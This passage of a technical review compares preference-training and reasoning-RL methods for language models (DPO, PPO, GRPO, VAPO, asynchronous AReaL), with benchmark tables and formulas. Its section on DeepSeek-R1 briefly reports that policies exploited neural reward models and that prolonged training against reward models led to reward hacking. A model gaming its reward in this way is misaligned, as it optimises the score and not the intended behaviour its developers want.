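| Test | Imitation only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score in the same test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Competition-level problems in APPS, Code Llama 34B | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

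Starting from a general instruction-following model, DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Training that model on the dataset's safe answers first raised the figure to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were equally safe or unsafe raised it to 95.8%. This supports the worry about answers outside the data, since DPO improved as its data came to resemble what the policy writes. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 42% to 30%, and to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%.

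The largest gaps are in programming, where test cases supply the reward. They are weaker evidence about learning from human preferences, where PPO has to rely on a fallible reward model. PPO also needed a large enough starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved slightly fewer introductory problems than imitation alone.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested preference training more broadly. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, separately with DPO and PPO on the same comparisons, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

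| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange (votes on posts) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI judgments) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judgments of separate qualities) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, but changing the dataset moved DPO's score by up to 6.3 points, and by up to 9.5 across all 14 datasets the researchers tried with it. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, whose voters seem to have favoured toxic answers. DPO learned that preference more fully than PPO did.

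The researchers rank the quality of the preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. The algorithm and the reward model are close in importance. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8, about as much as switching from DPO to PPO, and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. A reward model trained on more varied data scored far higher on a reward-model benchmark, 79.8 against 61.0, but produced a slightly worse policy. Prompts mattered only for narrow goals. With GSM8K's training questions as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before preference training.

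The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B and reported averages of 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO, or 65.8 for PPO with the larger reward model. One sentence in the paper nevertheless says that DPO did better with Llama 3 8B.

### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

Meta used PPO in the final stage of training Llama 2-Chat. For Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, it used supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) presents this choice as part of a general policy of keeping development simple enough to scale, and describes reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO as less stable and harder to scale. Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but it did not publish the supporting scores.

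Meta, however, applied DPO in several rounds rather than purely offline. Each round relied mainly on the newest comparisons, which included answers from the best models of earlier rounds. The data therefore stayed fairly close to the policy's current outputs, which removes much of the problem that Xu and colleagues had found.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Most comparisons of PPO with DPO change both the loss and the freshness of the data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates the two by also running DPO on new answers from the current policy. This online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both were far ahead of offline DPO, on tasks with and without verifiable rewards. DPO came close to the online result even when the model that wrote the answers was updated only occasionally. Old data thus seems to have hurt DPO more than its loss did.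 *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for image generation, where online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures. On one of them, online DPO had a win rate of 81.0% against the original model, compared with 61.7% for offline DPO.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offers another explanation. Iterative DPO usually adds an explicit preference model to label the new answers, and in controlled experiments, Zhang identifies that model as a key reason for the improvement. If this is right, offline training can recover some of the benefit. Zhang's method first learns a preference model, then trains the policy on that model's probabilities instead of win-or-lose labels. Both explanations may be correct, since iterative training normally uses both fresh answers and a preference model.

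*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that either RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on whether it is the reward model or the policy that cannot represent the ideal solution. Its experiments use only small models.

Researchers also continue to fix problems in offline DPO. HyPO, a hybrid method described in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), learns preferences from the fixed pairs but estimates the KL penalty on new, unlabelled answers, so the penalty again covers what the policy writes. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) replace DPO's fixed β with one adjusted for each pair, according to whether a slightly different value would separate the two answers better. They report higher chat-benchmark scores than most other DPO variants.

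Offline DPO remains a sensible choice for a team with good comparisons and little hardware. In the Tülu experiments it scored less than a point below PPO on average, and better data could raise scores by several times that amount. PPO makes most sense when a team has the resources to tune it, has a good reward model or reliable tests, and wants to train on prompts that have no comparisons. But online DPO, RLOO and GRPO can use such prompts too, so this is a reason to generate new answers during training more than a reason to keep the critic.

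By March 2026, *VRM* (2026) was describing a move in online preference training toward methods that depend less on a critic. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give a theoretical reason why this can work. A transformer's later tokens depend on its earlier internal states through attention, so the backward pass that computes the gradient also carries information about how those states affected the reward. In an idealised model with continuous actions, this signal equals the gradient of the value function on average. With real tokens it is an approximation, which the theory predicts is better when the policy is nearly certain of each token. (The paper counts PPO among the critic-free methods, although standard PPO trains a critic.)

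Most of the practical evidence against using a critic in preference training comes from experiments with short answers. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiment, answers averaged about 60 tokens with RLOO. Using the same advantage for all 60 tokens loses much less information than using it for thousands.

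## Training models to reason: the critic removed, repaired and tested again, 2024 to 2026

From late 2024, laboratories also used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write a long *chain of thought*, trying out and checking approaches, before they give a final answer. OpenAI introduced one such model, o1, in 2024 without naming its algorithm. DeepSeek published its method with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens, more than three times the number of decisions in a typical game of Dota 2. PPO uses a critic to assign credit across such long sequences, but DeepSeek trained R1 without one.

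### Rewards that a program can check

Reasoning models learn mostly from *verifiable rewards*. A program, rather than a reward model, scores each answer by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still shape the result by supplying the reference answers and tests, but they don't have to judge each new answer. Creative writing and open-ended questions can't be checked this way because several quite different answers can be good. Even within mathematics, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left multiple-choice questions and proofs out of its training data because its simple rule could not grade them well.

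DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. It applied reinforcement learning directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, without training it to imitate worked solutions beforehand. Each answer could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for being correct and one for keeping the reasoning between the required markers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Answers grew much longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

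DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have complicated the process. The finished R1 also had to handle ordinary requests, so DeepSeek trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

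### DeepSeek's case against the critic

R1-Zero and R1 used GRPO, with the average reward of 16 answers to the same question as the baseline. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper in the journal Nature, DeepSeek repeats its earlier objections to the critic, its size and the difficulty of training it, and adds three reasons for preferring GRPO to PPO:

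- A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward even harder to predict.
- PPO's KL penalty adds up over the tokens, which may discourage long answers.
- PPO needs extra tuning, above all of λ.

Revision makes prediction difficult, but a critic only has to estimate how often the model succeeds from a given point, not whether it will correct a particular mistake. PPO's total penalty for diverging from the reference model does grow with the length of the answer. If the policy diverges by 0.01 nats per token, R1's coefficient of 0.001 gives a total penalty of 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.1 for a 10,000-token one. An average over tokens, as in GRPO, would be the same for both. But PPO can run without the penalty.

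DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most public code, but came close at λ = 1. These results support GRPO as the choice that needs less compute, but they also suggest that much of PPO's poor performance came from the value of λ.

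DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited only recent drift. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, it set the clipping range ε to 10, compared with PPO's usual 0.2. A token with a positive advantage could become 11 times as probable as under the old policy before clipping removed its gradient. Tokens with a negative advantage were never clipped, because the lower limit was −9 and a probability ratio cannot be negative. DeepSeek found that a smaller ε removed the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while a larger one risked instability.

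### Why PPO's usual settings fail on long answers

GAE multiplies the weight of the final reward by λ for every token that separates it from the token receiving credit:

| Distance from the reward | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

At λ = 0.95, advantage estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic, as they already did in 200-token chat answers, so the critic's errors directly affect policy updates.

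The critic's training has the same weakness. For an early token, its usual target contains almost none of the final reward, because the target includes the advantage estimate. The critic learns about the outcome only indirectly, as better predictions near the end slowly improve predictions for earlier tokens. OpenAI Five's critic had an equally short reach, but it received rewards throughout the game and had seven million updates. A reasoning model gets one reward per answer and perhaps a few thousand updates.

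Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a second cause in how the critic was initialised. They had copied it from a reward model, and its low scores for unfinished answers made early tokens look better than expected, as in the summarisation work of Huang and colleagues. The researchers blame this bias for a sharp drop in answer length soon after training began and for the fall in accuracy that came with it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 5.6% on AIME.

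### Setting λ to 1

Hu and colleagues set both λ and γ to 1, so each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. This removes the decay but assigns blame less precisely. Suppose the critic gives a half-finished solution an 80% chance of success, then lowers it to 10% after the model makes a mistake. The final answer is wrong and gets a reward of 0. At λ = 1, the mistake and the correct steps just before it get an advantage of −0.8, while later tokens get −0.1. At λ = 0, the mistake gets −0.7 and nearly all other tokens get 0, which is much better if the critic is right. GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage.

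Open-Reasoner-Zero also dropped the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Its critic started from the base language model with a new output layer, which avoided the reward model's bias against unfinished answers. The policy took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. The method, which Hu and colleagues call vanilla PPO, was in practice a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline.

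With 32 billion parameters, the model scored higher than a DeepSeek model trained from the same Qwen base on AIME 2024, another mathematics test and graduate-level science questions. It needed a tenth as many training steps, but step count is a poor measure of computation because each step used 8,192 answers, 64 to each of 128 problems. The training data also differed, so the result shows that PPO with λ = 1 can train a good reasoning model, but not that it beats GRPO.

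### Training the critic first

To repair the critic, Yuan and colleagues trained it before the main run on answers from the unchanged starting policy, using the observed final reward as its target. During the main run, they continued to train it with λ = 1 but kept a separate λ below 1 for computing the policy's advantages. With these changes, the answers no longer collapsed in length.

| Method, limit of 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy |
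|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Repaired PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| Repaired PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Repaired PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Repaired PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the repaired PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Accuracy also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of the main run, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The result may have been lower with 150 steps than with 100 because the critic had begun to overfit.

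The low score at λ = 1 conflicts with the results of Open-Reasoner-Zero and of DeepSeek's own test. Batch size may explain part of the conflict. Hu and colleagues averaged each policy update over 8,192 answers, which reduces the noise from a high λ. Neither team tested this explanation.

Yuan and colleagues also argue mathematically that a separately trained critic adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation covers only the prediction that PPO subtracts as a baseline. When λ is below 1, PPO also uses other predictions from the critic in place of part of the final reward, and errors in those predictions still bias the gradient.

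### Repairs to GRPO

Methods without a critic had their own problems, including *entropy collapse*, in which the policy puts so much probability on its preferred tokens that it stops sampling alternatives. DAPO, a critic-free method from 2025, reduces this by changing the clipping range, and *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same change. PPO's symmetric range restrains rare tokens most. With ε = 0.2, a good token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Raising the upper end of the range from 1.2 to 1.28 lets the rare token's probability rise slightly more in each batch. After ten maximum increases in a row, it would have grown about 12-fold instead of 6-fold. The lower end stays at 0.8 because reducing it would let training push rare tokens toward zero.

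DAPO also corrects GRPO's mild treatment of long wrong answers, by averaging over all tokens in the batch at once instead of within each answer first:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ u_{i,t}\hat A_i\right)$$

Dr. GRPO, another method from 2025, removes GRPO's averaging within each answer and its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting advantage is the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

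Whether dividing by a group's standard deviation does harm depends on the reward. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 16 answers per question, the standard deviation of a group with mixed results lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division can at most about double one group's weight relative to another's. With continuous rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that in one version of a pendulum swing-up task, the standard deviations of different groups came to differ by a factor of more than 600. The division therefore gave situations with almost nothing left to learn as much weight as the most informative ones.

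### VAPO: a λ that depends on length

VAPO, from ByteDance, combines Yuan and colleagues' repairs to the critic with DAPO's two changes. Its main addition is a λ that rises with the length l of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With VAPO's setting of α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The advantage is therefore estimated mainly from the next 1/(1 − λ) tokens or so, which is always a twentieth of the answer. VAPO still depends heavily on its critic because the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of only about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, however long the answer is.

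VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which are rare and valuable on hard problems, and it samples 16 answers to each of 512 problems instead of one answer to each of 8,192. The researchers removed one change at a time:

| Version, Qwen 32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without several answers per problem | 55 |
| Without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
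| Without equal weight for all tokens | 53 |
| Without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | 47 |
| PPO with the usual settings | 5 |

The three changes concerning the critic matter most, though the higher clipping limit matters about as much as one of them, length-dependent λ. Three repeated runs all scored between 60 and 61, so the result does not depend on a single lucky run.

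Not all of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO on AIME 2024 came from the critic. VAPO was also trained to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO was not. Without that training VAPO scored 54, only four points ahead of DAPO, or about one of the test's 30 problems.

A critic also lets PPO learn from a single answer to each problem, whereas GRPO needs a group. In *Towards Better Training Signal*, Huang, Liu and Chen (2026) used this in a version of PPO that limits the product of the probability ratio and the advantage, instead of the ratio alone. A token loses its gradient when its total influence on the update becomes too large. This resembles the floor in Tencent's dual-clip PPO but applies to good actions as well as bad ones. On four mathematics tests, the modified PPO's best accuracies were 1.6 to 4.0 points higher than those of ordinary PPO. With one answer per problem, it was competitive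 with GRPO.

### Critics that reason, and critics that see the solution

Pretraining and a better λ improve how a critic learns, but the critic still has to judge a partial solution in one pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this is a fundamental limit. Some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, but most theorists believe that transformers answering in one pass cannot, whatever their size. The argument proves that hard cases exist, but it doesn't show that they include ordinary mathematics problems.

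Their experiment gives more direct support. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy would succeed from a given partial solution. They estimated the true rate by having the policy finish each partial solution several times. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results at every size varied widely across ten random seeds.

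Shan and colleagues therefore built a *generative critic*, which reads the problem and the partial solution, writes an analysis and ends with a score from 0 to 10. The prompt also gives the policy's size and recent success rate, since a better model is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. Without this information, GPT-5 judged the policy's chances poorly, even though it was better at mathematics than the policy. Before the main run, the critic learned from GPT-5's written analyses how to reason about the policy's chances, and then trained on the policy's actual results.

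Generative critics became more accurate with size and varied less between seeds. In training on mathematics, both generative critics and critics that output a number needed fewer samples than critic-free methods, and the generative critic eventually performed better. But it has to write an analysis for every segment of every answer, so it uses far more compute than the other kind.

Another approach gives the critic information that the policy lacks, as OpenAI had done in hide-and-seek. For a mathematics problem, this can be the reference solution. The extra information does not bias the gradient as long as the policy's choice of the next token does not depend on it.

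Wei and colleagues found that such a *privileged critic* predicted rewards much better than an ordinary critic but trained the policy no better. At the last token of an answer, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for the ordinary one. The resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 points on average over five tests. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, where knowing the solution does little to help predict whether the model will find it. The comparison used a high λ, which made the policy depend little on the critic's predictions. A better critic might matter more at a lower λ.

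### The same policy update with and without a critic

Most of these comparisons changed several things at once and used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, instead compared PPO and GRPO using the same policy objective in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. That objective discards any token whose probability ratio is outside 0.5 to 5, so neither method used PPO's normal clipping. Within each setting, both methods started from the same policy and trained on the same number of answers per update. They differed in how they computed advantages and how many answers they drew per problem, usually 16 for GRPO and one for PPO.

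The PPO runs used VAPO's length-dependent λ with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the start of a long answer, these settings give the observed outcome a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 respectively, so PPO relies heavily on the critic when α is low. All the PPO critics in the language-model runs started from a pretrained critic.

In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter agent typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests then checked the result. The table shows average test scores:

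| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
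| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points with 4 answers per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 or more answers per update, GRPO matched the two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at a batch size of 2,048.

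The smallest mathematics batches put GRPO at a disadvantage largely unrelated to noise in its baseline. With four answers per update, GRPO trained on two problems with two answers each, while PPO trained on four problems with one answer each. GRPO learned nothing from a problem if both answers were right or both were wrong. The terminal results at batch sizes of 128 and 512 are more relevant, because few developers would train with such small batches, but they are also less certain, because each comes from a single training run. Their error bars reflect repeated tests of the same finished model and leave out variation between training runs.

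### Why the batch size changes the winner

A larger batch averages away random noise in the gradient but leaves any bias from the critic. Wei and colleagues describe each method with two numbers. The *alignment* c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so it is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. The *noise scale* ν is the variance of the gradient estimate relative to the squared length of its average, as in McCandlish and colleagues' work with the Dota team. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

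$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 100 answers, the formula gives 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO, so PPO's less noisy gradient is the better guide. With 10,000 answers it gives 0.78 and 0.91. PPO can never exceed 0.8, however much data it collects, and GRPO overtakes it at

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 2000 - 500}{1 - 0.64} \approx 2{,}170$$

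where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. Relying less on the critic raises PPO's alignment, which moves the crossover to a larger batch or removes it.

The researchers tested this account on two simulated control tasks, the pendulum and the half cheetah, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 for the cheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. On the cheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every measurement from update 500 onward, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons.

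The critic was more useful on longer tasks. When an attempt earns one reward at the end, the variance of a simple policy gradient can grow in proportion to the number of actions. Lengthening the cheetah task from 5 to 200 actions raised GRPO's noise scale from 144 to 4,032. On the pendulum task, GRPO took the lead over PPO that relied heavily on its critic at a batch size of 4 for 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions. On the longest cheetah task, PPO that relied lightly on its critic was still ahead at a batch size of 65,536.

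These results help reconcile the earlier papers. Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged each update over 8,192 answers, enough for a noisy estimate at λ = 1 to work well. VAPO updated on 512 answers at a time and relied on its critic more heavily than any of the runs here, which makes sense if long chains of thought have a high noise scale. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured alignment and noise on answers that long.

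The control tasks also raise doubts about how much the critic helps by judging individual steps. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the version with α = 1.5 at every batch size, so a good estimate of the expected reward was enough on these tasks.

### When the critic pays for itself

A critic adds computation to every update but may allow smaller batches. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 answers per update scored 33.8, about the same as GRPO with 512 answers. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO took 91 GPU-hours and GRPO took 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. With pretraining included, a single PPO run would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

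At 2,048 answers per update, the order reversed, and GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 answers per update had the highest average score and used less computation than any run with a larger batch.

Generating answers took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on the terminal tasks. The estimates exclude the CPUs that run the agents' sandboxes. More attempts need more CPU time, so a small batch would save somewhat more than the estimates show. A critic should therefore be most useful where each attempt is slow or expensive, as with agents that run programs, call outside services or need another model to judge the result.

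These results come from one small starting model for each kind of language task. Wei and colleagues did not vary the size of the critic, and they stopped every run after a fixed number of updates, so the small-batch runs saw far less data than the large-batch ones. Mathematics and terminal tasks also differ in much more than length. The general pattern is better supported than any crossover point, and a developer with a larger model would have to find the right batch size by experiment.

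### What current models use

Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has largely followed DeepSeek in abandoning critics since R1, citing memory use, simpler code and the critics' unreliable predictions. Shan and colleagues write that PPO-style methods have fallen out of favour, and Yang and colleagues describe GRPO as widely used for reasoning models. These are general impressions from 2026, not counts of individual models.

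GRPO in its original form is no longer the only critic-free method. Wei and colleagues took their rule of discarding tokens with extreme ratios partly from INTELLECT-3, a model that the company Prime Intellect described in a December 2025 technical report. Some recent methods for training agents, such as SAO (2026), have also brought the critic back.

Much less is known about how the leading closed models are trained. OpenAI named PPO when it announced ChatGPT in 2022 but did not name the algorithm behind o1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not routinely publish such details, so GRPO's popularity among open models does not show whether the strongest reasoning models train with a critic.

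## Long tasks, stale data and self-play in language-model training, 2025 to 2026

While a chat model writes one answer and receives one score, a coding agent reads and edits files, runs tests and reacts to the results, so a single attempt can last an hour. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), every attempt had its own isolated copy of a software repository and a limit of 300 turns and 3,600 seconds. As in Dota 2, episodes in such tasks are long and vary in length, the environment responds to each action, and success or failure may become clear only at the end.

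Producing the attempts takes most of the time. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model worked on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Producing attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many GPUs as training had. Processors also sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. If nine attempts take five minutes and a tenth takes fifty, the processors that ran the nine wait 45 minutes before the next update. Developers have therefore returned to asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps generating data while the optimiser updates its weights, as in OpenAI's Rapid.

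### Asynchronous training in AReaL

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, describe one such system for reasoning models. Four members of the team had earlier built the game-training system SRL. AReaL runs these steps at the same time on different machines:

1. A controller sends prompts to the rollout workers, which generate answers without waiting for one another.
2. A separate service scores each finished answer, for example by running its code against tests, and the answer goes into a buffer.
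3. The training workers take answers from the buffer, oldest first, until they have a full batch. They update the policy with PPO and use each answer only once.
4. The rollout workers pause their unfinished answers and load the new parameters. They recompute the stored intermediate results for the text so far, then continue from the same token.

When the policy is updated while an answer is being generated, the answer can mix several versions of it, as a single Dota game did. Pausing answers midway for an update, instead of waiting for the longest one to finish, raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gain can be much larger with longer answers. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that a training step with sequences of up to 65,536 tokens took about 25 minutes with these mid-answer updates and more than twice as long without them.

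Both teams gave about three quarters of their machines to generation. OpenAI's Rerun had divided its GPUs equally between choosing actions and training.

AReaL limits staleness by holding back new prompts. If N is the number of answers requested so far, B the number in a batch and i the current policy version, the controller requires

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where η is the maximum staleness. Suppose a batch has 1,000 answers, the policy is at version 5 and η is 4. Training has used 5,000 answers so far, and the rule allows 10,000 in total, so up to 5,000 can be in progress or waiting. With η = 0, only one batch can be outstanding, which is ordinary synchronous training.

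Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with a synchronous version of the same system. The scores are for AIME 2024 in mathematics and LiveCodeBench in coding:

| Model and task | Hours, synchronous | Hours, asynchronous | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
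| 14 billion, coding | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion, coding | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The paper's headline speedup of 2.77 times comes from the first row. The same run was 2.3 times as fast as verl, an established synchronous system. Quality also held up on most other tests, though the 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.3 on AIME 2025 with asynchronous training and 50.0 with synchronous training. All the experiments used the same random seed, so small differences in either direction mean little.

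### Separating the two uses of the old policy

Ordinary PPO assumes that one old policy produced the whole batch, and it uses that policy's probabilities in two ways. They correct for the fact that the old policy, not the current one, chose the actions. They also set the point from which clipping measures how far the policy has moved. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, noticed that only the correction needs the policy that produced the data. Any recent policy can anchor the clipping. Their *decoupled* objective is

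$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{m_t}{q_t}\,\min\left(r_t\,\hat A_t,\ u_t\,\hat A_t\right), \qquad r_t = \frac{p_t}{m_t}$$

Here q_t is the action's probability under the policy that produced the data, m_t is its probability under the anchor policy, and p_t is its probability under the current policy. As before, u_t is the clipped version of r_t. If the anchor policy produced the data, m_t/q_t equals 1 and the formula becomes standard PPO.

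Suppose a good token had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote it, and later updates raised that to 0.3. Standard PPO computes a ratio of 1.5, which is already above the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. With the latest policy as the anchor, the ratio starts at 1, and training can raise the probability to 0.36 before the gradient disappears. The factor m_t/q_t, here 1.5, prevents bias in the gradient by correcting for the older policy having chosen this token less often than the anchor would.

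Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by holding data back for a fixed number of rounds, each of 65,536 timesteps. Using the latest policy for both purposes made training highly unstable even with short delays. Using the data-producing policy for both was more stable but slowed learning. With the decoupled objective, performance fell little until the data was about eight rounds old. When the data was very old, however, anchoring to the policy that produced it helped keep training stable.

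Hilton and colleagues originally aimed to make PPO insensitive to batch size. With smaller batches, PPO replaces its old policy more often, which loosens the limit on how far the policy moves over a given amount of data. They instead anchored the policy to a moving average of its past parameters, which kept the anchor's age constant. In a test with Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO, they also adjusted the learning rate and the normalisation of advantages. Cutting the number of parallel games from 256 to one then changed the final normalised score by only 0.05.

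AReaL clips updates relative to the model's parameters at the start of each training step, because keeping a moving average of a large language model's parameters would take too many computing resources. This requires an extra pass through the network to compute the probabilities that the starting parameters assign to the tokens in the batch. Each step contains four successive updates, so the model can move far enough from its starting parameters for clipping to take effect.

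AReaL's version of PPO has neither a critic nor a KL penalty. A correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 5. After normalisation across the batch, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The experiments therefore test PPO's clipping on stale data, but not its critic.

### How much staleness is acceptable

Fu and colleagues varied the maximum staleness for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with and without the decoupled objective:

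| Maximum staleness | Tokens trained on per second | AIME 2024, standard PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 129,000 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 269,000 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 357,000 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 357,000 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 372,000 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
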